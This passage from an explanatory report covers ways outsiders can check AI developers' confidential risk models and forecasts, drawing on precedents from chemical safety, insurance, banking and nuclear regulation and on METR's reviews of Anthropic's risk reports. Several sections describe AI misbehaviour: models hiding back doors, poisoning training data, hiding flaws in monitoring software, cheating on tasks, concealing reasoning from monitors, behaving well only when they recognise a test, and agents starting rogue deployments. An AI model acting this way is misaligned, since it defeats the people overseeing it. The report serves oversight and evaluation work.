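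In August 1999, the US *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* closed that route for at least a year. It ordered the government to assess both the danger of posting the data online and the safety benefits of disclosure, and then to write permanent rules. The rules had to let any member of the public see paper copies for a limited number of plants anywhere in the country. Congress chose paper because the FBI worried most that someone abroad could anonymously search the data for every US plant. Providing paper copies in a supervised room makes that very difficult while still letting people learn about nearby plants.

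The assessments found that online posting would increase the risk of attacks and that disclosure would probably make accidents rarer and less severe. The evidence for the benefit came from another public database, which covered toxic emissions. Plants that newspapers had called the worst polluters appeared to cut their emissions much more than others did. Critics replied that regulation and economics explained most of the cuts, and that reactions to actual emissions are a poor guide to reactions to hypothetical accidents. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the Department of Justice and EPA accepted that several factors had contributed but kept their conclusion. They had too little data to quantify either the risk or the benefit.

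The final rule created at least 50 reading rooms, which are still open. According to the EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors show photo identification and sign a form. They may read the analyses and take notes, but may not remove or mechanically copy them. Each person can read the analyses for up to 10 plants anywhere in the country per calendar month, plus those for all the plants that could affect the area where they live or work, if they can prove their address. The agencies chose 10 because it would let most people read about every plant that threatened them and a few others for comparison.

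At the limit of 10 plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read about 15,000. The limit barely affects a worried resident but seriously hinders someone looking for the deadliest target in the country. It does little to stop an attacker who has already chosen a plant, or a large group that divides up the list.

Officials can use the data for emergency planning, but face fines of up to $1 million a year in total if they wilfully disclose it without permission. Qualified researchers can get the data, including the plants' names, if they don't pass it on. Anyone can use an online service to check whether an address might lie in a danger zone. The EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) explained that this service helps people understand the risk without disclosing the underlying information.

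AI developers could copy the address service by telling the public whether a forecast crosses an agreed danger level within a year, without releasing the forecast itself. The reading rooms would suit only some AI material. They work because a single plant's analysis is useful mainly to its neighbours, and the danger comes from collecting thousands of analyses. But a new training method may be short enough for a rival's engineer to remember after one reading.

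### Secure hardware and cryptography

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) called on-site reviews the preferred format but considered them unfeasible at the time. They recommended combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. Anthropic has since let METR's staff into its offices, but technical safeguards could still help with material that a developer won't show even to on-site reviewers.

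The most developed way to protect secrets during a review is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip. It keeps data encrypted while the computer works on it, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it is running. The developer puts in its AI model, the reviewer puts in secret test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. A similar program could combine a developer's private risk model with a reviewer's private estimates about attackers and return an estimate of the added harm.

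Developers have begun to try this. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot that the nonprofit OpenMined ran on Nvidia H100 chips with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used biology questions and an openly available AI model as a stand-in for Anthropic's. OpenMined later announced a test with real secrets in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, which refers readers to Google DeepMind and the AI auditing institute AVERI for details. The US government's AI testing centre is also researching such methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. These projects all concern tests of AI models, and using enclaves to review forecasts or risk models is still only an idea.

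Anthropic notes that not all AI chips fully support enclaves. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an enclave doesn't show whether the developer loaded the right AI model or a better-behaved one. Answers to reviewers' questions can also reveal secrets. If a reviewer can ask whether a hidden number is above or below a chosen value, ten well-chosen questions narrow the range about a thousandfold, so the agreement should limit the number of questions.

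Joint computation lets several parties calculate a result from numbers that none of them reveals. Suppose developers A, B and C expect to reach a danger level in 3, 5 and 10 months. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's number (3) | 7 | −9 | 5 |
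| B's number (5) | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| C's number (10) | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | −4 | 11 |

Each developer publishes only the total of the parts it holds. The totals add up to 18, so the average is 6 months. (Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that a single part reveals nothing.) But if A and B share their numbers, they can subtract them from 18 to find C's. The method also can't detect a developer that enters a false number.

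A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation on secret numbers gives a certain result without revealing them. In the earlier risk model, the developer could prove that its secret inputs keep the added risk below the promised limit of 0.01, and anyone could check the proof. This would rule out arithmetic mistakes but would not show that the inputs were true, so a developer that entered 90% for its safeguards when its tests had shown 50% would still get a valid proof. Proofs for a small spreadsheet are practical, but proving a large AI model's calculations takes far more computing power than running the model.

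Both methods are well established in cryptography, but there seems to be no public example of a leading AI developer using either one to let outsiders check a forecast or risk model.

### A sealed forecast

A developer that won't show its forecast to anyone today can use a hash to prove later what the forecast contained. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 program always produces 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to make two files with the same hash.

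Suppose that in January 2027 a developer expects its log-perplexity to reach 0.70 in June:

1. It writes the forecast in a file, with an exact definition of the test.
2. It adds a random number about 77 digits long.
3. It calculates the hash of the whole file and publishes the hash that day.
4. In July it publishes the file, including the random number. Anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one from January.

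Without the random number, a rival that guessed the wording could calculate the hash for each of the next 24 months in well under a second and see which one matched. The random number would force the rival to try about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for each month.

If the hashes match in July, the developer hasn't altered the forecast since January. But its staff may have expected April and sealed a forecast of June to seem less alarming. The developer may also have sealed twelve forecasts, one for each month of 2027, and opened only the one that came true. If it published the hashes in scattered places, or gave each to a different journalist, people might not notice the other eleven.

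A public register would expose a developer that seals many forecasts on one question and later opens only the correct one. A neutral body would list every sealed forecast with the developer's name, the date, the hash, the question it answers and a deadline for opening it. Forecasts outside the register would earn no credit, and any still sealed after the deadline would count as wrong. Twelve entries on one question would look suspicious immediately, and opening them would show that eleven were wrong. The register would also show how often a developer had revised its forecast, even while the contents were secret.

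The developer could seal the predicted date and the plans for computing power as separate files, each with its own random number, and set a later deadline for opening the plans. Outsiders could then check the prediction without immediately learning a trade secret.

Honesty is harder to check, but a reviewer with access to the developer's systems could compare the sealed file with the forecast that managers actually use for planning. A reviewer who has to destroy all copies could keep the file's hash and use it years later to confirm that the developer had opened the same document. The register would also build a track record. If a developer gave 20 independent date ranges, and each really had its stated 80% chance of being right, the chance of 10 or fewer coming true would be only about 0.3%.

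## Testing a confidential model without publishing it

Outsiders can check a sealed forecast only after its deadline. A reviewer who needs an answer sooner can choose the inputs to a forecast or risk model and study the outputs, while the developer keeps the workings secret. Insurance, banking and nuclear regulators have used versions of this approach for years.

### Four tests

A standard test is a fixed set of inputs that every developer runs through its own confidential forecast or risk model so that a reviewer can compare the outputs. For example, the reviewer could give every developer the two data points from the earlier forecasting example and ask how much computing power it would take to reach a log-perplexity of 0.70. The reviewer could infer an assumed floor of zero from an answer of 136 units, or a floor of 0.6 from an answer of 512, so the answer itself may need protection. A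 developer could game the test by using a version of its forecast tuned to give reassuring results.

A reviewer can test a forecasting model against past outcomes by entering what people knew at an earlier date and comparing the model's prediction with what happened. Because the developer could tune the model to outcomes it already knows, an unedited forecast that staff wrote before the event is much better evidence than a new forecast of a past event.

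Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones most affect the result. The reviewer specifies a change, such as safeguards that block 80% of harmful help instead of 90%, and gets a new result. If the developer chooses the changes, it can make them too small or leave out the weakest assumption.

A challenger model is a separate model that the reviewer builds to check the developer's result. The reviewer enters facts about the AI model and its safeguards, gets a second estimate, and looks for the cause of any difference from the developer's. This takes the most work of the four, but it can expose a mistake in the structure of the developer's risk model. The developer can game it by supplying a flattering selection of facts.

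### Florida's hurricane models

Florida insurers set home insurance prices partly with computer models that simulate many hurricanes and the damage they would do. If a model overstates losses, homeowners pay too much, and if it understates them, an insurer may run out of money after a storm. In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel that decides which models insurers may use to justify their prices.

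The companies that build these models refused to explain them at public meetings because competitors could sit in the audience or read the transcript. In 2005 the legislature exempted their trade secrets from its open-records and open-meetings laws. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the resulting process:

1. The company files a detailed submission, including forms with standard outputs such as expected losses by ZIP code. The commission puts the final version online if it accepts the hurricane model.
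2. A team of outside experts in statistics, meteorology, engineering, insurance and computing reads the submission and sends questions in advance.
3. The experts visit the company, examine data and code, and watch the hurricane model run live. The live run is there to stop the company from recalibrating it "solely for producing desirable results".
4. The company removes trade secrets from the experts' draft report. If the experts dispute that a passage is secret, it goes into a sealed envelope for the commission, with the team leader's signature across the seal.
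5. The commission discusses the secrets at a closed but recorded meeting. The company hands out 18 numbered copies of its slides and collects them before anyone leaves the room.
6. The commission votes in public. A hurricane model that fails any one standard is unacceptable.

Two of the forms show how much reviewers can learn from a model's outputs. Form S-4 compares the hurricane model's losses with insurers' actual losses from five named hurricanes, from Irma in 2017 to Milton in 2024, as far as data exist for the latest two. The model has to generate the winds itself, so the company can't improve the match by using a published wind map. It could still pick insurers whose losses happen to fit. A separate form, which companies may keep secret, leaves less room for choice because it uses claims from one named insurer, Citizens Property Insurance Corporation.

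In Form S-6, a standard test, the commission supplies 100 combinations of inputs for each of three hurricane categories (1, 3 and 5). The inputs include the air pressure at the centre, the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, and the speed at which the storm travels. Each imaginary hurricane moves due west across southern Florida, where an identical $100,000 house stands at each of 682 points about three miles apart. The company returns the total loss for each of the 300 runs and the average loss at each point, in a fixed file format.

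Companies describe the shape of a hurricane's winds in different ways, so the commission can't give them all the same value for that input. Instead, it gives them a percentile to look up in their own distributions. For an entry of 0.345, each company uses the value that 34.5% of its distribution falls below. AI developers could answer questions about their private estimates in the same way.

From the 300 results, the experts calculate how strongly each input affects the loss. In the commission's demonstration, the distance to the strongest winds contributed about 17% of the uncertainty in losses from a category 1 hurricane and 89% for a category 5 hurricane. A company's model could therefore handle weak hurricanes well and strong ones badly, and a test with only one scenario might not reveal this. The test also varies the inputs together, so it can catch combinations that changing one input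 at a time would miss.

The experts examined at least six hurricane models between February and May 2025, according to the commission's Professional Team Reports (2025) on KCC, Moody's, CoreLogic/Cotality, Impact Forecasting, Florida International University and Verisk. Most visits took three or four days. The university's model, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, went through the same kind of review as the commercial ones.

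The *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025) shows how a visit can let experts check a company's documents against its source code. Verisk had used the wrong set of historical storms in its first forms, and sent four corrected forms a few days before the experts arrived. During the visit, the experts wanted to understand the order of steps in Verisk's surface wind calculation. They read the source code and found that it matched the company's documents. They still hadn't reached a consensus when the visit ended, so they met Verisk online a week later and asked it to explain the method to the commission in the closed session. The report is public and includes the fact that the experts had questions about the calculation, but the method stayed secret.

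The commission defines "accurate" as meeting its standards, so acceptance doesn't guarantee that a hurricane model will predict the next storm's losses. The process also depends on having enough experts. In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for a meteorologist and a statistician, although the visiting team had 11 members to draw on.

### European banks' internal models

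Banks have to fund part of their business with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The riskier a bank's assets, the more capital it needs, and European supervisors let some banks measure that risk with their own models. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, so it has a reason to understate its risk. An AI developer has a similar reason to understate risk if a low estimate lets it release an AI model sooner.

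The European Banking Authority (EBA) runs a standard test every year of banks' internal models for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. For its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), all 43 EU banking groups that use such models, across 13 jurisdictions, valued 105 financial instruments and estimated the risk of imaginary portfolios made from them.

The banks first report what each instrument is worth today. They should roughly agree on this even if they disagree about risk, so a wide spread suggests that some have misread the instructions. In the 2024 exercise, the spread for currency instruments was 19%. It fell to 3% the next year, mainly because the EBA clarified how to record one type of contract. Without comparing these values, the EBA might have taken the confusion over instructions for a real disagreement about risk.

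The EBA measures the spread with a formula that ignores extreme answers:

D = (Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁)

A quarter of the banks' answers lie below Q₁ and a quarter lie above Q₃. If Q₁ is 86 and Q₃ is 114, D is 28/200, or 14%. The table gives the average spread for three measures of risk, with an example of the range that would contain the middle half of the answers.

| Measure | What it estimates | Spread in 2020 | Spread in 2025 | Example of the middle half in 2025 |
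|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | A loss that the portfolio should rarely exceed | 18% | 14% | 86 to 114 |
| Stressed value at risk | The same, using data from a period of market turmoil | 29% | 27% | 73 to 127 |
| Incremental risk charge | Losses when companies or governments default on their debts or become more likely to | 49% | 43% | 57 to 143 |

To find out why the answers differ, the EBA also used a single method to calculate value at risk from the daily profits and losses that banks had submitted. The spread generally shrank but did not disappear, so the choice of method explains only part of it. Banks also choose which period of turmoil to use, and answers tended to be closer among those that used 2008–2009. A reviewer of AI risk models could similarly replace one secret component with a common one and see how much disagreement remains.

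National supervisors then question the banks whose answers stand out. EBA (2026) reported that the supervisors had limited concerns and considered most deviations justified. Agreement among the banks is weak evidence of accuracy because all 43 could share a mistake. A bank that knows supervisors will question outliers may move its answers towards the average, even if the original answers were better.

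The European Central Bank (ECB) carried out a much deeper check between 2016 and 2021. According to Finadium, it conducted 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks to ensure that the results of internal models differed only when the risks did. ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings that banks had to address. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) gave the example of banks underestimating their losses when a borrower goes bust.

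The corrections added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the banks' risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Banks need capital equal to at least 8% of that total, as *For EU banks, there can be no 'back to normal'* explains, so the minimum requirement rose by about €22 billion. *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks* reports that the average ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points.

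If the banks' mistakes had been random, the corrections should have largely cancelled out. The 12% increase fits their incentive to understate risk, although the ECB probably also looked harder for underestimates than overestimates. For AI, this suggests using a cheap standard test every year to decide where to look, and occasionally sending people to read the workings.

### The nuclear regulator's own risk models

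US nuclear plant operators estimate the chance of an accident by tracing how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage a reactor's core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own risk models of every operating reactor, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which it can use to check the operators' estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Atomic Speedometers* compares the operators' calculations to a car's speedometer and the NRC's to a police radar gun.

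In 2016 the NRC considered giving up its own risk models, called SPAR, to save money. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) describes two alternatives. The first was for the NRC to run the operators' models. Staff estimated that switching would cost $7.9 million, plus $3.2 million a year afterwards, compared with $3.0 million a year to keep SPAR. A more detailed analysis also found SPAR cheaper, but staff never finished it, and the inspector general told the NRC to document reliable costs. The second alternative, which the industry preferred, was to accept the operators' results. The NRC stopped considering it because relying on unverified results would compromise its independence.

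When the NRC compares SPAR results with the operators', the differences come mostly from assumptions about inputs and about what the analysis covers, and less from the risk models themselves. An AI reviewer whose challenger model disagrees with the developer's should therefore compare the inputs first. This may require only the developer's assumption register.

Some people in the industry consider SPAR too pessimistic. The operators' risk models are usually more detailed, but NRC staff reply that leaving out detail doesn't necessarily make a result more pessimistic. In January 2017 one operator asked the NRC to use the operator's model whenever the two differed significantly, provided the operator's was more detailed and had passed peer review. AI developers would probably make the same argument, and they would be partly right. But even a crude challenger model can help a reviewer find an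 input that deserves a direct check.

A challenger model also needs accurate information. The NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* requires each SPAR model to represent the plant as built and as operated. NRC inspectors can check a pump in person, but an AI reviewer who can't see the safeguards has to rely on the developer's description of them. To model misuse in cyberattacks, a reviewer could start with the nine risk models that Murray and colleagues published, which leave out safeguards, and add the safeguards from the developer's own records.

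### Microsoft's score on OpenAI's test

AI companies have already made one comparison of this kind. In November 2026, after OpenAI published its log-perplexity series, Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.828, which is slightly worse. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said the two were in the same ballpark, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

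Suleyman said these two numbers are directly comparable because the companies share a tokeniser, although PYMNTS reported more broadly that labs' scores are not. The caution about needing scores per byte applied to other developers. Suleyman added that the industry will also need other test texts, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's was "a special case".

The score gives outsiders some evidence about an earlier private claim. In October, Suleyman told staff that Microsoft's base model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*. The published scores support the claim that the model is stronger by a narrow margin, at least for predicting OpenAI's code, but they can't confirm how much computing power it needed.

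OpenAI may have had an advantage because the test used its own code, which could resemble other code in its training data. A company that holds the test text could also train on it, deliberately or by accident. A neutral body could avoid both problems by running the test itself on new text collected from many places after all the AI models had finished training.

Microsoft's result comes from testing an AI model, so it checks only one point on the curve behind a capability forecast. The neutral body could also test the forecasts by asking each developer to predict its next AI model's score on the common text, sealing the prediction and comparing it with the result. OpenAI has recently released a new AI model every two or three months, so a record of outcomes would build up quickly.

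### A standard test for risk models

A reviewer could give every developer the same three scenarios:

1. Criminals use an AI model to attack small companies with ransomware. Police and insurers have records of such attacks, so the reviewer can compare some of the answers with past outcomes.
2. A small group seeks an AI model's help with a biological weapon. The scenario gives only numbers, such as how many groups try, and leaves out technical details.
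3. An AI model working inside the developer hides a flaw in the software that monitors it. The answer depends mostly on how well the developer checks its own systems.

As in Florida, the scenarios should differ enough that no single assumption dominates them all. Each developer would first assess an imaginary AI model with fixed abilities and safeguards, so that any difference in their results came from the risk models. It would then repeat the assessment with its own AI model and real safeguards.

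Suppose one scenario uses the numbers from the earlier worked case: 20 attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success that full help from AI would triple, and an AI model that refuses 90% of harmful requests. Two invented developers return the following form:

| Result requested | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes a year without AI | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Successes a year added by AI | 0.004 | 0.026 |
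| The same, if the AI model refuses only 80% of requests | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| The same, if refusals stay at 90% but AI leads to five extra attempts a year | 0.010 | 0.038 |

The first row works like the banks' valuations, because any developer that has understood the instructions should get 0.02. In the second row, B's answer is more than six times A's. The third row helps to explain this difference. When refusals fall from 90% to 80%, A's answer doubles but B's rises by only about 37%, as one would expect if A assumes that attackers ask once and B assumes that they ask up to ten times. The reviewer can infer this without seeing either risk model, and can then ask A why it assumes that attackers ask only once.

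The form should also include changes to inputs within each developer's private range. For example, the reviewer could ask for the result with the estimate of AI's help set to the developer's 90th percentile. A developer that reports a very narrow range would then have to defend it.

To prevent gaming, the reviewer should choose the input numbers on the day of the test and watch the run, as Florida's experts do. The developer should also show that it is using the same file managers used for their last release decision. A hash can confirm this if the reviewer recorded one at the time of that decision. All the developers should answer before any sees another's results, since they might otherwise copy each other. With only four or five developers, the EBA's measure of spread would mean little, so the reviewer should look at each answer individually.

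### The shortage of past disasters

Banks and insurers can compare their risk models with many past losses. AI developers can do this for fraud and some cyberattacks, but there have been few or no AI catastrophes to compare with. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, because a 1% yearly risk still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, which is unlikely when AI models change every few months.

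Even in established fields, risk is hard to estimate when data are thin. Banks' results vary about three times as much for the incremental risk charge, which concerns relatively rare defaults, as for ordinary value at risk. The EBA attributes this partly to the measure's complexity, but the rarity of defaults probably contributes. Hurricane modellers have more than a century of storm data, yet Verisk's estimate of average yearly losses in Florida rose by 7.7% when the company added the 2021 and 2022 seasons.

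Nuclear power is the closest of the three precedents because serious reactor accidents are also rare. Analysts can instead study the more common failures that might lead to one, such as a pump that doesn't start. An AI reviewer can likewise measure how often testers get past the safeguards or how quickly staff respond to an alarm. But attackers look for new ways around a safeguard, and an AI model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. These measurements also can't reveal a path to disaster that nobody has thought of.

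A standard test can therefore show that developers disagree about a catastrophic risk without showing who is right. If their answers to the biological scenario differ tenfold, a legislator should see the whole range, because an average would make the risk look much better understood than it is.

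## Reviewing a developer's written risk assessment

A standard test only works on a risk model that produces numbers, but most of what developers write about catastrophic risk is argument in prose. A reviewer has to identify the premises the argument needs and ask for the evidence behind them. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this way three times between August 2025 and May 2026, and published its criticisms. Each review ended after Anthropic had released the AI models concerned, so METR was checking a decision the company had already made.

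### October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that an AI model would act on its own initiative in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They examined nine ways this could happen, such as the model hiding a back door in code or poisoning the data used to train the next AI model, and judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 very low but not negligible. They relied mainly on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

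METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted draft report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy.

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected to rely on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a brief explanation. One assumption was that nobody had penalised the AI model in training for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning. A model penalised in this way might keep cheating but stop writing about it, which would falsely reassure staff who read its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that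 they might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak reassurance because one employee is unlikely to know the truth about every item on a list that covers training methods, test results and unusual features of the AI model.

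Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR judged them by four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of material the developer removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons the developer gave in public.
3. Balance: whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether the removed text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

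The last criterion helps readers most, because they learn from it whether they can follow the dispute from the public text. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how Opus 4 differed from the AI models before and after it, including how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) Anthropic had used. METR agreed that the numbers should stay private but asked Anthropic to tell readers that it had shared such an estimate, which Anthropic did. METR could not verify the estimate.

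METR agreed that the risk was low, but its main reservation was about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with a bad motive would have to plan its deception in writing, where monitors could see it. METR replied that concealing a motive might be simple enough for training to turn it into something like an instinct, so the model would write nothing down. Similarly, a model might recognise a safety test and behave well during it without mentioning it. METR considered this unlikely for a model as limited as Opus 4, but the objection will be more serious for stronger models.

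An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. Bowman and colleagues said they largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern, and that the process had led them to revise their threat models substantially. The process also supported changes to training meant to keep the AI model's written reasoning honest.

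### March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had three weeks to review it instead of ten. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on five redacted passages, an internal critique and written answers from Anthropic. METR used all of these again in its next review. It accepted all five redactions and wanted only one label changed, because the passage cut for "public safety" also protected the company's operational security. One of the four passages marked as intellectual property contained none, but METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

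METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had more doubts about Anthropic's reasoning this time. Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's tests had not caught. For example, METR found 19 runs in which it cheated on METR's tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. Tests that missed these minor faults might also have missed worse ones. METR also expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour.

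Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's objections but raised new worries. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

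METR also found a missing premise by comparing the 2026 report with the 2025 one. The 2025 report stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give Claude more chances to sabotage research there. The 2026 report did not list this premise among those that would have to hold for its conclusion to cover later AI models, and METR said it should be included.

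METR (2026) added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model's abilities were limited. The next review focused on that survey.

### May 2026: the survey behind "very low"

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a separate document of more than 100 pages, and METR reviewed the section on the danger that AI might automate research, especially research on AI itself. Anthropic argued in four steps that Opus 4.6 did not pose this danger:

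1. Staff do not believe that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months.
2. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so Opus 4.6 is not close to automating those either.
4. Without full automation, the risk is very low.

The staff survey carried so much weight because Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so these tests could no longer show that its abilities were limited. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

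The most damaging flaw was in the answer options. Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

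The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 participants at random and all of them had answered no, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed, because there would still be a 5% chance of picking 16 people who all said no. METR also wanted to know how much access the participants had to the AI model, and for how long. It was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limit of what a model could do if they had barely used it. Its own controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers had already made it doubt that people answer such surveys accurately, even about their own work.

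The survey's wording was also a concern. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a stricter level in Anthropic's safety policy, and a bold sentence at the top described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was fair to tell staff what the survey was for, but that the title and the bold sentence might nudge them towards ruling the level out. Staff could also see the expected answer in the table's label before they gave their own.

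The way Anthropic handled the answers could have biased the result further. At first, eleven people chose the lowest option, three said a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted only the five who gave higher answers, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the AI model on reflection. This may well be true, but some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, and nobody asked them. Correcting mistakes in only one direction will push a result in that direction even if everyone is honest. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

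In its summary of the result, Anthropic also wrongly reported that none of the five participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had written in its March review that all five changed their answers, and it learned otherwise only through further correspondence with Anthropic. An outsider who reviews a summary can therefore repeat its mistakes.

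The other major flaws would have remained even with a perfect survey. Anthropic had considered only full automation, and METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research well before that. Its example was an AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the direction. Suppose those tasks take up 90% of researchers' time and AI cuts that to almost nothing. People would still do the remaining 10%, so research could go up to ten times as fast without being fully automated. Limited computing power for experiments would probably keep the real figure lower, but a far smaller acceleration could still matter.

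METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other fields, but the report gave no argument for doing so. An AI model could in principle become dangerous in biology or hacking first. METR suggested comparing AI models with human experts in each field, or running trials of how much they help. METR lacked the expertise to investigate this itself.

METR still agreed with the overall conclusion because its own tests had found limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report. But a developer has no evidence from public use when it decides whether to release a model, or when it only uses a model internally. In those cases, a survey like this one might be most of the available evidence.

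METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the corrections Anthropic was expected to make. The updated version dropped only two objections, because Anthropic was expected to clarify that one person had never directly answered and that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements, a word missing from the report. It kept the criticisms of the survey's design and of the wider argument, and reached the same verdict. METR recommends that people read the original, which records what the developer got wrong before the corrections. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews, but did not.

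This is the clearest case so far of an outsider exposing a weak assumption in a developer's risk assessment, and it required surprisingly little access. Anthropic's published documents show that the survey had 16 participants and that five had first answered differently. But METR found the problems with the options and the framing by reading the questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. The wording METR quoted contains no obvious trade secret, so Anthropic could probably have published it and let any survey researcher find the same faults. Reviewers of any risk report that relies on staff opinion should ask for the blank questionnaire first.

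METR also recommended evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as how quickly training methods are becoming more efficient and how much the company spends on each input to its research. A reviewer of a capability forecast would request these figures too.

### The four-company pilot

In February 2026, while it was still reviewing Anthropic's reports, METR began an assessment of its own that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how the work went:

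1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal AI models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what they could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR combined this with public evidence and its own tests, and sorted the findings by whether agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity.
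3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to stop.

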